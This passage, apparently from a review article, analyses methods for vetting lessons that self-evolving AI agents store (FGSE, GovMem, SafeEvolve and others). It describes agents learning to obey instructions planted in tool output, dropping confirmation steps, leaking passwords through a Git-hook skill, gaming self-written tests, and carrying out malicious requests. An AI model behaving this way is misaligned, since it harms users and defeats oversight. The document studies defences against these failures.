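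The researchers tested the reviewers by applying different approval rules to the same set of proposed lessons, which people had labelled as correct or wrong.

| Rule for storing a lesson | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A approves | 90% | 60% |
| Reviewer B approves | 88% | 68% |
| Both approve | 82% | 88% |
| Random choice of equally many | 68% | 32% |

The figures also allow a rough check of whether the two reviewers' errors are independent. Reviewer A missed 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B missed 32%. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% of the wrong lessons. The actual figure was 12%, so these two reviewers show little sign of sharing mistakes. However, the paper gives no counts, and the percentages would fit a set of 125 lessons with only 25 wrong ones, in which case 12% is three lessons. The paper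 also does not compare this pair with two copies of the same model on this set.

The full system's results allow an indirect comparison between mixed and single-model teams. On retail customer-service tasks, agents succeeded 88.6% of the time with lessons from the mixed team, and 86.6% to 87.1% when one model played every role. The mixed team without the final vote also reached 87.1%. These differences are small, and without results from repeated runs it isn't clear how much of them is due to chance.

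The effect on the stored lessons was larger. Three people who didn't know which method had produced each lesson found the trap in 22% of lessons from simple self-reflection, 16% from ReasoningBank, 11% from a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts, and 5% from the mixed team. The number of lessons they read is again unpublished. Voting added about 6% to the tokens the models used to build the store, but the whole process used 1.85 times as many tokens as simple self-reflection.

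Zhu and colleagues also compared removing lessons that people had confirmed as wrong with correcting them. They selected cases in which the agent would retrieve such a lesson and ran the agent 60 times each with the lesson unchanged, removed, and corrected. With the lesson unchanged, the agent repeated the mistake in 50% of runs and succeeded in 40%. Removing the lesson changed these rates to 30% and 55%, and correcting it changed them to 20% and 65%. A reviewer who can correct a lesson may therefore do more good than one who can only reject it.

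All of this review still depends on models reading the same trajectories. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), which is about agents that write scripts for chip-design software, concludes that evolving memory needs an external gate based on ground truth. It also warns that agents can game tests they write for themselves.

### Repetition across agents

Agreement among several agents can be a reason to trust a lesson more, provided they learned it independently. Five agents that read the same outdated manual will agree and all be wrong. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a gate called GovMem, which groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event so that they don't count as independent evidence. GovMem then looks for counterevidence, checks where the claim applies and decides whether to store the lesson, reject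 it or send it to a person.

The researchers tested GovMem and several alternatives on 120 candidate lessons from their own project's traces and reports. People had judged 67 of these lessons safe to store. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Policy | Stored automatically | Wrongly stored | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 120 | 53 | 0 |
| Check source and scope | 105 | 39 | 5 |
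| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 45 |
| Send every correlated lesson to a person | 61 | 2 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 |

GovMem made the fewest mistakes, but mostly because it made few decisions automatically. Sending every lesson with correlated evidence to a human reviewer was almost as safe and gave the reviewer much less to read. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and present GovMem as a diagnostic tool, not an efficient way to fill a lesson store.

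Repeated support for a lesson can be misleading. In a breakdown of 83 of the candidates, 7 of the 46 with independent support were unsafe to store, compared with 16 of the 22 whose support came from a copied source, a shared prompt, a shared tool or the same agent repeating itself. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a lesson could count as safe only if its support was independent or someone had explicitly verified it.

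### What human reviewers decided

Qi and colleagues then collected 361 candidate lessons from public runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Two people reviewed 133 of them, settled their disagreements, and found none safe to store automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed an earlier verification check, and marked the other 19 as needing further review.

The "verification" in these 11 cases was usually text such as standard output from a testing program, a list of warnings or a file listing. It looked like proof that something had worked, but it didn't support the lesson. Other candidates described one debugging session as if it were general knowledge, or claimed that a fix had succeeded when the agent had only read the code.

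The researchers chose the 133 lessons because they were likely to cause trouble. Besides the 11, the set had 72 that GovMem's rule would have stored but that already looked suspicious, and 50 borderline cases. Nobody gave the other 228 the same review, so the finding doesn't mean that no lesson from a coding agent is safe to store. Most of the rejected lessons also seem to have been useless or unsupported rather than dangerous. The researchers had planned to test whether wrongly stored lessons cause harm later but hadn't done so.

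The two reviewers often disagreed. They gave the same answer for 78 of the 133 lessons (58.6%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.208, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious lesson or investigate it further, and the reviewers never both wanted to store a lesson. People may therefore be fairly consistent about what to keep out of the store for now but much less consistent about what to discard for good, a pattern that suits quarantine better than deletion.

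### Human approval in practice

The open-source memory library behind *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, altk-evolve, has a web interface, a command-line tool and a Python client for developers and reviewers. The same model usually runs the agent and extracts its lessons, and in the paper's study it also merged them. A person who reads the lessons may therefore be the only reviewer whose errors are likely to differ from the model's. However, that person can use the web interface to keep a bad lesson from reaching the agent only if new lessons are held there until someone approves or rejects them.

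Holding lessons until a person has reviewed them can take up a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose an agent completes 200 tasks a day and writes three lessons for each, the most that ReasoningBank allows. If people had to read the same share of lessons as in Qi and colleagues' project, GovMem would send them about 415 lessons a day, and the simpler rule for correlated evidence would send about 295. At two minutes each, that is roughly 10 to 14 hours of reading. Two minutes is optimistic if the reviewer has to open the trajectory.

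An operator could reduce the review load by requiring approval only when a lesson removes a confirmation step, involves credentials or moves from a private store to a shared one. This filter would catch many notes that turn one user's permission into a general rule. It would also catch the Git-hook skill if it flagged environment files as containing passwords. It would miss harmless-looking advice to break a task into steps and keep going, which can also make an agent less safe.

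Reviewers also need more than the text of the lesson. Reviewers in Qi and colleagues' study saw links to the supporting traces, the relationship between the sources, the conditions under which the claim should hold, and any counterexamples. With that information, a person can notice that a lesson has lost a restriction or gives the wrong cause for a failure. The reviewers also had to write down a reason for each decision.

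Even a careful reader with the full record has to guess how the agent will use a lesson. A reviewer can judge whether "you don't need to keep asking me" accurately records what a user said about deleting an old to-do file, but can find out only by running the agent whether it will also stop asking before it deletes a customer database.

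## Reviewing a lesson by testing it

Testing a lesson measures its effect on an agent, so nobody has to predict that effect from the wording. The agent attempts a task, called a probe, once with the candidate lesson and once without it, and a checker compares the outcomes. For the note about not asking for permission, one probe might be to clear out a simulated customer database, with the checker recording whether the agent asks first.

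The result depends on the probes and the checker. A harmful lesson can pass because no probe covers the situation where it does harm, or because the checker doesn't count that harm.

### Writing a lesson so that it can fail

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, present Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), a procedure that treats each new lesson as a claim that may be false. They began by studying lessons that an agent wrote freely after each task. They tested every lesson on four groups of tasks: the original task with small variations, new tasks that call for the same approach, tasks that look similar but call for a different one, and tasks the agent had already solved. For each group C they calculated the average change in score:

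Δ_C(u) = average over x in C of [J(Θ ⊕ u, x) − J(Θ, x)]

J is a score between 0 and 1 from the task's verifier, a program that checks the outcome. Θ is the current agent, and Θ ⊕ u is the same agent with lesson u added to its memory.

Many lessons helped on tasks of the same kind but did damage on tasks that only looked similar. Lessons that didn't clearly state when they applied did the most damage, both on these lookalikes and on tasks the agent could already do. Keeping only the lessons that improved the original task didn't stop errors from building up. When the researchers added a condition to lessons that helped on some tasks and did harm on others, some kept their benefit and did less harm. The results are plotted without printed values, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

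FGSE therefore requires every lesson to have four parts. One lesson about booking flights looks like this:

- **Precondition:** The user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, destination and dates.
- **Behaviour change:** Before searching, the agent selects the round-trip option and fills in both dates.
- **Expected effect:** The search contains both dates and the round-trip setting.
- **Verifier:** A program checks the state of the booking database.

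A small model or a set of rules scores how well the current situation matches the lesson's precondition, from 0 to 1. The lesson takes effect only if the score is at least 0.5.

### From candidate to stored lesson

After each task, a model proposes up to three lessons in this form. The system adds each one to a temporary version of the agent, leaving the store unchanged, and by default runs 40 probes:

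- Eight transfer probes match the precondition but differ from the original task in their details. The lesson should help on these.
- Sixteen counterexample probes try to make the lesson misfire. Some lie at the edge of the precondition, some fall just outside it, some are tasks the agent has already solved, and some are decoys that look right but need different behaviour.
- Sixteen regression probes are further tasks that the agent can already do.

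The probes come from the archive of solved tasks, variations on the original task, and tasks that a model invents. The system discards probes that the verifier can't score reliably, then picks those most likely to expose a fault in the lesson. With a limit of eight probes per lesson, this method found roughly twice as many bad lessons as choosing probes at random.

Let Δ(x) be the score on probe x with the lesson minus the score without it. The system calculates three statistics:

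G = average of Δ(x) over the transfer probes

P = share of counterexample probes where Δ(x) < 0 or the expected effect is missing

D = average of max(0, −Δ(x)) over the regression probes

It commits the lesson to the store if

G ≥ 0.03 and P ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01

A lesson has to meet each of the three conditions separately, so a large gain can't make up for a high failure rate. The formula for D also ignores improvements, so doing better on one old task can't offset breaking another. One failure in 16 counterexamples is 6.25%, which is over the limit on P, so a lesson has to pass all of them.

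Read literally, the definition of P treats a missing expected effect as a failure even when the lesson shouldn't apply. For example, if the user wants a one-way ticket, a good agent leaves the round-trip option alone, so the flight lesson's expected effect should be missing. That lesson still passed all 16 of its counterexamples, so the researchers presumably require the expected effect only where the lesson is supposed to act.

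The system tries once to repair a lesson that helps but sometimes applies when it shouldn't. In AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, an agent learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The lesson had a gain of 10.4%, but it failed 3 of 16 counterexamples and caused 2.7% damage, because it also applied when the user wanted to add a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. The system looked for a narrower precondition that would keep the probes where the lesson worked and exclude those where it failed. The new version applies only if exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. On fresh probes built for it, this version had a gain of 7.6%, no failures and 0.8% damage, so the system added it to the store.

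A lesson can't always be narrowed. Another agent learned to act on urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. This lesson improved results on several transfer probes, since tools often give sensible instructions. But it failed 5 of 16 counterexamples, which included messages that an attacker might plant. No narrower condition separated the good cases from the bad ones, so the system rejected the lesson.

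### What FGSE's gate kept out

In one run, Tang and colleagues tested 380 candidate lessons and committed 104. Another 101 had enough gain that a gate measuring only the intended benefit would have stored them, but they failed the other conditions. On average, these lessons failed 22.8% of their counterexamples and caused 4.85% damage.

The committed lessons had an average failure rate of 1.28%, which doesn't fit the default settings. With 16 counterexamples and a 5% limit, a lesson can be committed only if it has no failures. The run may have used more probes, or the researchers may have calculated the average differently.

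They also removed parts of the system one at a time. In the table, a harmful lesson is one that entered the store and then lowered performance on tasks outside the test. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Version | WebArena success | Counterexample failures | Harmful lessons among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| No transfer probes | 36.8% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| No counterexample probes | 37.4% | 18.6% | 10.6% |
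| No regression probes | 38.2% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Free-form lessons | 35.6% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
| Model judge instead of verifiers | 36.7% | 13.8% | 9.4% |

Free-form lessons did slightly worse than lessons that were never tested against counterexamples, so stating a lesson's conditions seems to matter about as much as testing them. Replacing the verifiers with a language model's judgment removed most of the protection. Removing any of the checks lowered success on WebArena, so none of them made the agent less useful. That makes sense when "harmful" means bad at the task, because rejecting harmful lessons then also improves performance.

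The paper reports these rates without counts. If each was based on about 100 stored lessons, the counterexamples reduced the number of harmful lessons from about 11 to 4. A separate breakdown by benchmark gives rates of harmful lessons ranging from 1.9% for school mathematics to 13.1% for memory of long conversations. Their average is 7.4%, about twice the headline figure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

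Testing also adds a lot of work. Running 40 probes with and without the lesson takes 80 runs per candidate, and up to 240 for every task the agent finishes. Tang and colleagues report that their most efficient settings needed only 20 to 40 verifier calls per candidate, so an operator can avoid many of these runs by using fewer probes or reusing earlier results.

### How many probes are enough?

Suppose that a lesson misfires in a share p of the situations where it might come up. If n probes are independent, the probability that it passes all of them is

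(1 − p)^n

A lesson that misfires 10% of the time has an 18.5% chance (0.9^16) of passing 16 probes. If an agent proposes 100 such lessons, about 18 will pass. To show with 95% confidence that the misfire rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 probes without a misfire, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is at most 0.05. Sixteen probes without a misfire show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about 17%.

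| True misfire rate | Chance of passing 16 probes | Chance of passing 59 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 55% |
| 5% | 44% | 5% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 3% | Almost none |

The first row shows that when the gate allows no failures, a longer test rejects more of the lessons that rarely misfire. With 59 probes, it will reject almost half of the lessons that misfire only 1% of the time. A tester who wants to keep those lessons needs an even larger set of probes and a rule that permits a few failures.

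Running the same probe several times doesn't solve the problem. FGSE averages the repeated runs of a task and counts them as one probe, so five runs of each of 16 tasks still give only 16 chances to meet a situation where the lesson misfires. Repetition does make a harmless lesson less likely to fail by chance. The default settings count any drop in the score as a failure, and averaging reduces the random variation that can cause such a drop. Giving both versions of the agent the same random seed also reduces this variation, and FGSE does so when the environment allows it.

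Tang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a more cautious gate, which compares the thresholds with confidence bounds instead of raw averages. If a lesson passes this version, its true gain, failure rate and damage all meet the thresholds with a probability of at least 1 − α. When a lesson passes all n counterexamples, the theorem's upper bound on its failure rate is

1 − exp(−L/n), with L = ln((n + 1)k/α_F)

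where k is the number of candidates under test and α_F is the share of the permitted error assigned to this statistic. For one candidate and α_F = 0.05, 16 clean probes give an upper bound of 31%. Bringing it down to 5% takes 158 clean probes. That is more than the 59 from the direct calculation because the theorem uses a looser inequality.

The other two bounds are even harder to meet. At the same error level, the theorem subtracts more than 2.4 from the average gain on eight transfer probes. A gain can't exceed 1, so no lesson could pass. Certifying damage below 0.01 would take 862 regression probes, even if none showed damage. The gate in the experiments uses raw averages, and the theorem gives it no guarantee at these sample sizes.

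The theorem also assumes that the final probes are fresh, meaning nobody used them to write or narrow the lesson, and that they are a random sample of some population of tasks. FGSE instead picks the counterexamples it rates as riskiest. A clean result on 16 difficult probes may be better evidence than one on 16 random probes, but it doesn't give a misfire rate for ordinary use. If the system that generates the probes misses a type of situation entirely, more probes from the same system won't reveal it.

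### Choosing lessons that work together

FGSE tests each new lesson with the current store in place, but it doesn't search for the best combination. Shang and colleagues add that step in Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, the system with Cold, Warm and Hot tiers. A new skill must pass three checks to move from Cold to Warm:

- Ordinary code confirms that the skill has all the required fields in the right format.
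- The agent attempts a set of held-out tasks with and without the skill, and its overall success rate must not fall.
- A language model reads the skill once, looking for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe operations.

The second check is more lenient than FGSE's regression test because it compares totals. A skill that fixes two tasks and breaks one passes.

Skills can also pass individually and still conflict. One might tell the agent to save its changes before every step and another to keep the working folder untouched until the end. To choose the Hot tier, the system starts with an empty set H and looks for the Warm skill that most increases

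f(H) = average success on the held-out tasks with the skills in H

It adds that skill if the measured score rises, and repeats the search until no remaining skill helps. This procedure may not find the best set. With 15 candidates there are 32,768 possible sets, and the researchers don't claim that the greedy choice comes close to the best one.

The paper estimates that each round needs no more than 14 joint tests. That figure fits a system that ranks the skills once and tries each in turn. Searching for the best remaining skill after every addition could take up to 120 tests. The paper also states that the replay check needs no calls to a language model, but this can only be true of the scoring, because a language model drives the agent during the replay. If each joint test consists of three runs through 14 tasks, 14 tests would require 588 attempts. At the agent's usual rate of roughly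 0.9 million tokens per attempt, that is about half a billion tokens.

After five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2, the agent with the gate solved 72% of tasks with 37 skills, while the agent that stored everything solved 50% with 179. The gated agent's score rose every round, from 52% to 58%, 62%, 68% and finally 72%. The two agents were level after round 3, and the gated agent pulled ahead only when the other's score fell. The final gap of 11 tasks out of 50 is probably too large to be due to chance alone. However, the agents distilled their skills from these same 50 tasks, and Shang and colleagues call the scores an optimistic upper bound.

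The researchers then disabled one part of the gate at a time.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No model review | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No replay of individual skills | 62% | 45 |

Replay made the largest difference, at five tasks. The model review, the only check that covers unsafe operations, made a difference of two tasks, and the format check one. These totals don't support the paper's conclusion that each check catches different skills; that would require a list of what each check rejected. Without joint selection, the agent had 21 more skills and solved four fewer tasks. Conflicts between skills could explain this, as could a longer, more crowded prompt.

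The evidence from new tasks is thinner. On 25 tasks that neither the learning nor the gate had used, the final set of skills helped five different models:

| Model | Three hand-written skills | Gated skills | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 (used for learning) | 8 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 2 |
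| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 4 |

Gains for all five models suggest that the skills contain knowledge that isn't specific to one model. But the comparison is with three hand-written skills, and the paper gives no result for the ungated store on these 25 tasks, so the gate may have little to do with the improvement. The paper does compare the two stores on 200 single-command tasks. The agent solved 138 with the gated store and 131 with the ungated one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

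A more basic weakness is that the replay set has only 14 tasks. A skill that ruins 10% of tasks has a 23% chance of ruining none of the 14. The system also uses the same 14 tasks for every skill in every round, so it will tend to select skills that happen to suit them.

Some of the 37 skills in the Hot tier probably entered because of noise in the scores. A skill enters only if it raises the measured score, and the smallest possible increase over 42 attempts is 2.4 points. Thirty-seven increases in a row would add at least 88 points, far more than the agent improved on any set of tasks, so the system must have remeasured its starting score along the way.

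### Running a skill again before storing it

A much simpler test is to repeat the task. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate software by clicking and typing. When the agent succeeds at a task, a model turns the run into a small program that can repeat it with new values, such as a different name to enter in the address book. The program checks the screen before each action and doesn't call a language model, so on a web benchmark it ran 8.5 to 13 times as fast as the agent.

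Before storing a program, the system resets the environment, runs the program from the start and uses the benchmark's own evaluator to check whether the task is done. The program must finish without an error and pass the evaluation. The evaluation catches programs that run without an error but don't complete the task. One program for adding a contact opened the form, filled it in and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared in the address book. Because every step had run, a monitor that checked only the steps would have reported a success.

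Li measured how many more or fewer tasks the agent solved on its second pass through each benchmark, when it could use the programs from the first pass.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Change with the check | Change without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena (shop administration) | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

These figures are averages over five repetitions each on the phone and desktop benchmarks and four on the web benchmark. The benchmarks are tiny, but the agent did better with the check in 13 of 14 paired runs and equally well in the other. An agent that stored unchecked programs got worse at tasks it had just done.

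The web result shows that a strict check can hurt performance. The check rejected about 83% of the programs there, mostly for good reasons, which left the agent with nothing to replay, and in that version it didn't attempt the task afresh. Once Li had the agent do so, the loss shrank from 4.0 tasks to 1.0. A rival system that replays recorded actions without checking them first did just as well on the second pass, because it also returned the task to the agent when a recording failed. So a rejected lesson should leave the agent no worse off than if it had never learned it, and a good fallback can make up for some missing checks.

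Verifying a program on one task gives little evidence about how it will affect others. With programs from six desktop tasks available, the agent completed an average of 16.7 of 30 different desktop tasks, compared with about 20 in a single run without them. Sometimes the agent retrieved a program for the wrong application because the two requests shared words such as "open" and "message". FGSE's decoys are designed to find this kind of failure. In the median case, verification took about 1.6 times as long as the original task on the phone and 2.2 times as long on the desktop.

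### Testing for usefulness and testing for safety

All three systems mainly test whether the agent completes its tasks. The Git-hook skill would do well in any of them if the verifier checked only that the hook exists and runs. The skill transfers to other projects, leaves the agent's existing abilities intact, and works again in a clean environment.

A safety test needs a verifier that can detect the harm. For the Git hook, a tester could put a fake password in the environment file, ask the agent for the standard hooks, commit a change so that Git runs them, and watch the network for the password. The probe fails if the password leaves the machine, regardless of how the user's request scored. FGSE can use such a verifier, and in its experiments on planted instructions it rejects a lesson that improves task success but makes attacks more likely to work. It catches this problem because its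 probes include attacks, and the same three statistics would miss it without them.

The regression probes have a similar gap. FGSE draws them from tasks the agent has solved, so they may miss a lesson that makes the agent lose a good habit of refusing or asking first. This matters for execution bias, where lessons from harmless work make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests. A safety archive would need to include past refusals and requests for confirmation, and its verifier would have to count them as successes. It would also need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, or the gate could favour lessons that make the agent refuse everything.

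Joint selection could also account for harm by admitting a skill to the Hot tier only if the success rate rose and the harm rate on a fixed set of harmful requests did not. Shang and colleagues didn't test this. With noisy measurements, the harm condition would need a margin.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on the harm. An operator may not mind a lesson that sometimes makes the agent pick the wrong calendar event, but few would accept one that makes it leak passwords 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 independent probes with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. For severe harms, removing the dangerous step from the lesson is usually more practical than showing by sampling that it rarely causes harm.

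### When no reliable verifier exists

FGSE leaves out any probe that its verifier can't score. This keeps bad measurements out of the gate, but the test then covers only those effects of a lesson that the verifier can check. A database can show that a refund went through, but not whether the agent was tactful or its medical advice suited the patient.

Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, describe a system that tests lessons without an official verifier. One agent explores an environment, invents a task and writes the criteria for success. A second agent attempts the task, and a language model judges the result. After a failure, another model writes or revises a lesson, and the second agent tries again from a fresh start. The lesson passes if the agent then succeeds three times in a row. After eight failures in total, the system abandons that version of the task.

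Three successes in a row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent gets several chances. If it would solve the task half the time without any help, each chance has a probability of 1/8, and there are up to seven chances after the first failure. The probability that a series of useless lessons produces a pass is

1 − (7/8)^7 = 61%

For a task that the agent would solve only one time in five, this falls to 5.5%. Running the agent equally often without the lesson would show the difference, but the procedure does not do this.

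The accepted lessons still raised the average success rate from 44.3% to 60.2% on AppWorld, from 57.5% to 67.5% on a set of retail customer-service tasks, and from 31.7% to 36.0% on a benchmark of business workflows. So a model judge can be good enough to build a helpful store. But the success conditions concern only the task, and Edy and colleagues don't test whether the lessons make the agent more likely to do harm. When a model's judgment replaced the verifiers in FGSE, 9.4% of the stored lessons were harmful, close to the 10.6% without any counterexamples.

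A lesson that nobody can test reliably should therefore not enter the store just because it hasn't failed. The operator can quarantine it until a person has read it, or admit only the part that a verifier can check. For the refund lesson, that part might be the steps for entering a refund, while existing policy would still determine whether to grant one.

### When the trial itself is dangerous

Testing a lesson means letting the agent act on it. Li points out that rerunning a program is safe only if the environment can be reset or if repeating the action changes nothing. Benchmarks meet this condition because every task begins from a scripted starting point. Outside a benchmark, an agent testing a lesson about paying invoices could pay the same invoice twice.

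Li names three alternatives but tests none of them. The system could inspect the final state without repeating the action, for example by looking for the payment in the bank record. It could run the lesson in a sandbox, an isolated copy that sends no real payments or messages. Or it could perform the action inside a transaction and then undo it, as many databases allow.

Inspecting the final state confirms that the original run worked, but it can't show what the lesson would do on another task. Rolling back a transaction can restore a database but can't unsend an email. A sandbox permits the widest range of tests, including attacks and mistakes that nobody would allow on a live system, but its results apply only as far as it resembles the live system. If the simulated bank accepts every payment, for example, the test won't show how the agent behaves when a real bank blocks one.

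Some lessons cannot be tested safely under realistic enough conditions. An operator can still require the agent to stop before the irreversible step and get a person's approval. For a lesson about making payments, for example, the agent could prepare each payment as the lesson describes, and a person would decide whether to send it.

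## Reviewing a lesson again when it is used

A lesson that passes every test can still go wrong later, because the tests cover a limited set of situations at one point in time. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) gives two examples, one where the context is different and one where the facts have changed. A web agent learns to filter a table and edit the first row, which fails when a table has a different sort order. Another agent stores a hint about a software interface, and the hint stays in the store after a new version of the interface makes it wrong.

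Some harm appears only when the agent applies a lesson to a new request or retrieves it alongside others. Some systems therefore keep checking lessons after admitting them. FGSE, for example, monitors the lessons it has committed.

*Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a "retention-forgetting dilemma" for agents in changing environments. An agent that keeps every lesson acts on outdated rules, while one that discards every lesson that fails has to relearn those lessons when the old conditions return. A review at the time of reuse therefore needs ways to limit or suspend a lesson as well as remove it.

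### SafeEvolve and the Git-hook skill

Mao and colleagues' SafeEvolve runs one check when a skill is written and further checks during use. It wraps around an existing learning method, which still writes the skills. The agent in the researchers' Git-hook episode did not have this defence, but the published rules and settings are detailed enough to work out how SafeEvolve would treat the skill.

A language model called the critic first reads the proposed skill and its lineage, which here includes earlier revisions, audits and results in use. It returns a risk score ρ between 0 and 1 and marks any unsafe passages. Its prompt lists six kinds of risk, and the Git-hook skill matches at least two of them: sending data to an untrusted destination and mishandling secrets. The prompt also tells the critic to pass ordinary useful skills and not to penalize a skill just for lacking warnings.

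If the critic finds a problem, a second prompt, the deleter, removes the marked passage or narrows a rule that is too general. For the Git hook, it could delete the step that sends the environment file and keep the steps for creating and installing the hook. It isn't allowed to add anything, so it couldn't tell the agent to ask before sharing such files. This restriction stops the deleter from inventing new procedures, but it also stops SafeEvolve from adding the stopping conditions that lessons from harmless work often lack.

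The critic then rereads the edited skill, which replaces the original only if it still loads and its risk score has fallen. SafeEvolve makes at most two attempts. If neither works, the original skill enters the library unchanged with the audit attached, so the Git-hook skill could still enter with its upload step.

The algorithm retires any skill with a risk score of 0.6 or more, and it runs this check right after adding new skills. A Git-hook skill that scores 0.8 should therefore be retired before the next task, but one that scores 0.5 would remain available.

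SafeEvolve also estimates how useful each skill is, u, and ranks skills by u − ρ. If the Git-hook skill had a usefulness of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5, it would score 0.4 and rank above a skill with a usefulness of 0.3 and a risk of 0. SafeEvolve uses the same score to choose which skills to drop when the library exceeds 32 skills.

After each task with a harmful outcome, the system adds one to the harm count of every skill the agent retrieved. It retires a skill after two harmful uses, or if its usefulness is below 0.35 after two observations. A Git-hook skill whose risk the critic underrated could therefore leak passwords twice before the system retires it. The harm count also rises only if a judge spots the delayed upload.

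In the researchers' own demonstration, a user first asks for a diagnostic service that sends data about each machine to an outside address. In a new session, a user then asks for a standard pipeline for Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software. Without SafeEvolve, the agent retrieves a saved skill and writes a pipeline that sends out the machine's environment variables. With SafeEvolve, it retrieves no unsafe skill and writes a pipeline without the upload. Two of the four skills from this episode were still unsafe, so the protection here came from keeping the agent away from unsafe skills that remained in the library.

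### What SafeEvolve-UP adds

Deleting an unsafe step can break the procedure around it. SafeEvolve-UP, where UP refers to protecting usefulness, has three additional safeguards:

- The deleter must preserve the skill's structure and its harmless steps.
- The system replays a small set of harmless tasks with the edited skill. It accepts the edit only if the change in usefulness, ΔU = U(edited) − U(original), stays above a threshold chosen on separate episodes.
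- A skill with a risky use first drops in the retrieval ranking. Repeated risky use leads to a reversible quarantine, and only stronger evidence leads to retirement.

If an edit fails the replay, the main algorithm quarantines the original skill, but the appendix also allows the system to keep using it. The choice matters because edits tend to fail the replay when a skill's useful and unsafe parts are hard to separate.

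### Comparing the defences

Mao and colleagues compared both versions with three alternatives on the OpenClaw agent. SecureClaw, a plugin from the security company Adversa AI, audits the agent's setup and tightens it with fixed rules. ClawKeeper combines safety skills, plugins that act while the agent runs, and a separate monitoring program. The third, a control, manages skills on the same schedule as SafeEvolve but uses only information about whether they load and help with harmless tasks. It can downrank or retire a skill but can't edit it.

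The researchers tested each defence with two learning methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill, on the 75 harmless new-session tasks from SkillMisevo-Bench, for a total of 150 task runs per defence. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Defence | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Harm with AutoSkill (of 75) | Harm with EvoSkill (of 75) | Harm in total (of 150) | Tasks completed (of 150) |
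|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 11 | 21 | 32 (21.3%) | 80 (53.3%) |
| Usefulness-only control | 46 | 12 | 0 | 12 (8.0%) | 108 (72.0%) |
| SecureClaw | 37 | 7 | 0 | 7 (4.7%) | 90 (60.0%) |
| ClawKeeper | 38 | 11 | 0 | 11 (7.3%) | 89 (59.3%) |
| SafeEvolve | 13 | 5 | 1 | 6 (4.0%) | 61 (40.7%) |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 17 | 6 | 2 | 8 (5.3%) | 78 (52.0%) |

The drop from 32 harmful tasks to 6 is too large to put down to chance, but these results can't be used to rank the defences by safety. SafeEvolve, SecureClaw and SafeEvolve-UP differ by only one or two tasks. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 150 is about 2% to 8.5%, which includes the harm rate of every other defence in the table. Some of the six cases may also be errors by the judge, whose false-alarm rate was 4.4% on the human-labelled runs.

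The differences in usefulness are clearer. The agent completed 29 fewer tasks with SafeEvolve than with SecureClaw, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. On these results alone, an operator would have good reason to prefer SecureClaw. SafeEvolve-UP narrows the gap to 12 tasks, which could be due to chance. The paper's abstract emphasizes that SafeEvolve kept usefulness within 0.4 points during learning, but the main loss of usefulness came afterward, in the new session.

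The agent retrieved far fewer unsafe skills with SafeEvolve, which is one clear advantage. This could matter if an operator later moved the skills to an agent without SecureClaw's protection, though the researchers didn't test that.

The results also differed greatly between the learning methods, which the totals don't show. With EvoSkill, every defence nearly eliminated the harm, including the control that had no safety information. The evidence for safety-specific checks therefore comes from AutoSkill, where the control did not reduce harm and SafeEvolve lowered it from 11 tasks to 5. That is encouraging, but a difference of six tasks out of 75 could be due to chance.

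The defences did little to stop the agent from carrying out openly malicious requests. During learning, it carried out 70.4% of them without a defence and between 66.0% and 68.9% with one. Reviewing skills limits what the agent keeps from a harmful task, but the agent still needs to refuse the task.

### What retirement costs

The researchers also removed one part of SafeEvolve at a time. The counts again cover 150 tasks in the new session.

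| Version | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeEvolve | 13 | 6 | 61 |
| No deleter | 12 | 11 | 67 |
| No harm counts | 10 | 6 | 48 |
| No safety retirement | 26 | 8 | 91 |

Removing the deleter led to five more harmful tasks. Removing the harm counts didn't change total harm in the new session, but during learning, harm on harmless tasks rose from 20 to 37 out of 450. Neither result is consistent across the two learning methods. Without harm counts, for example, harm in the new session fell from 5 tasks to 2 with AutoSkill and rose from 1 to 4 with EvoSkill.

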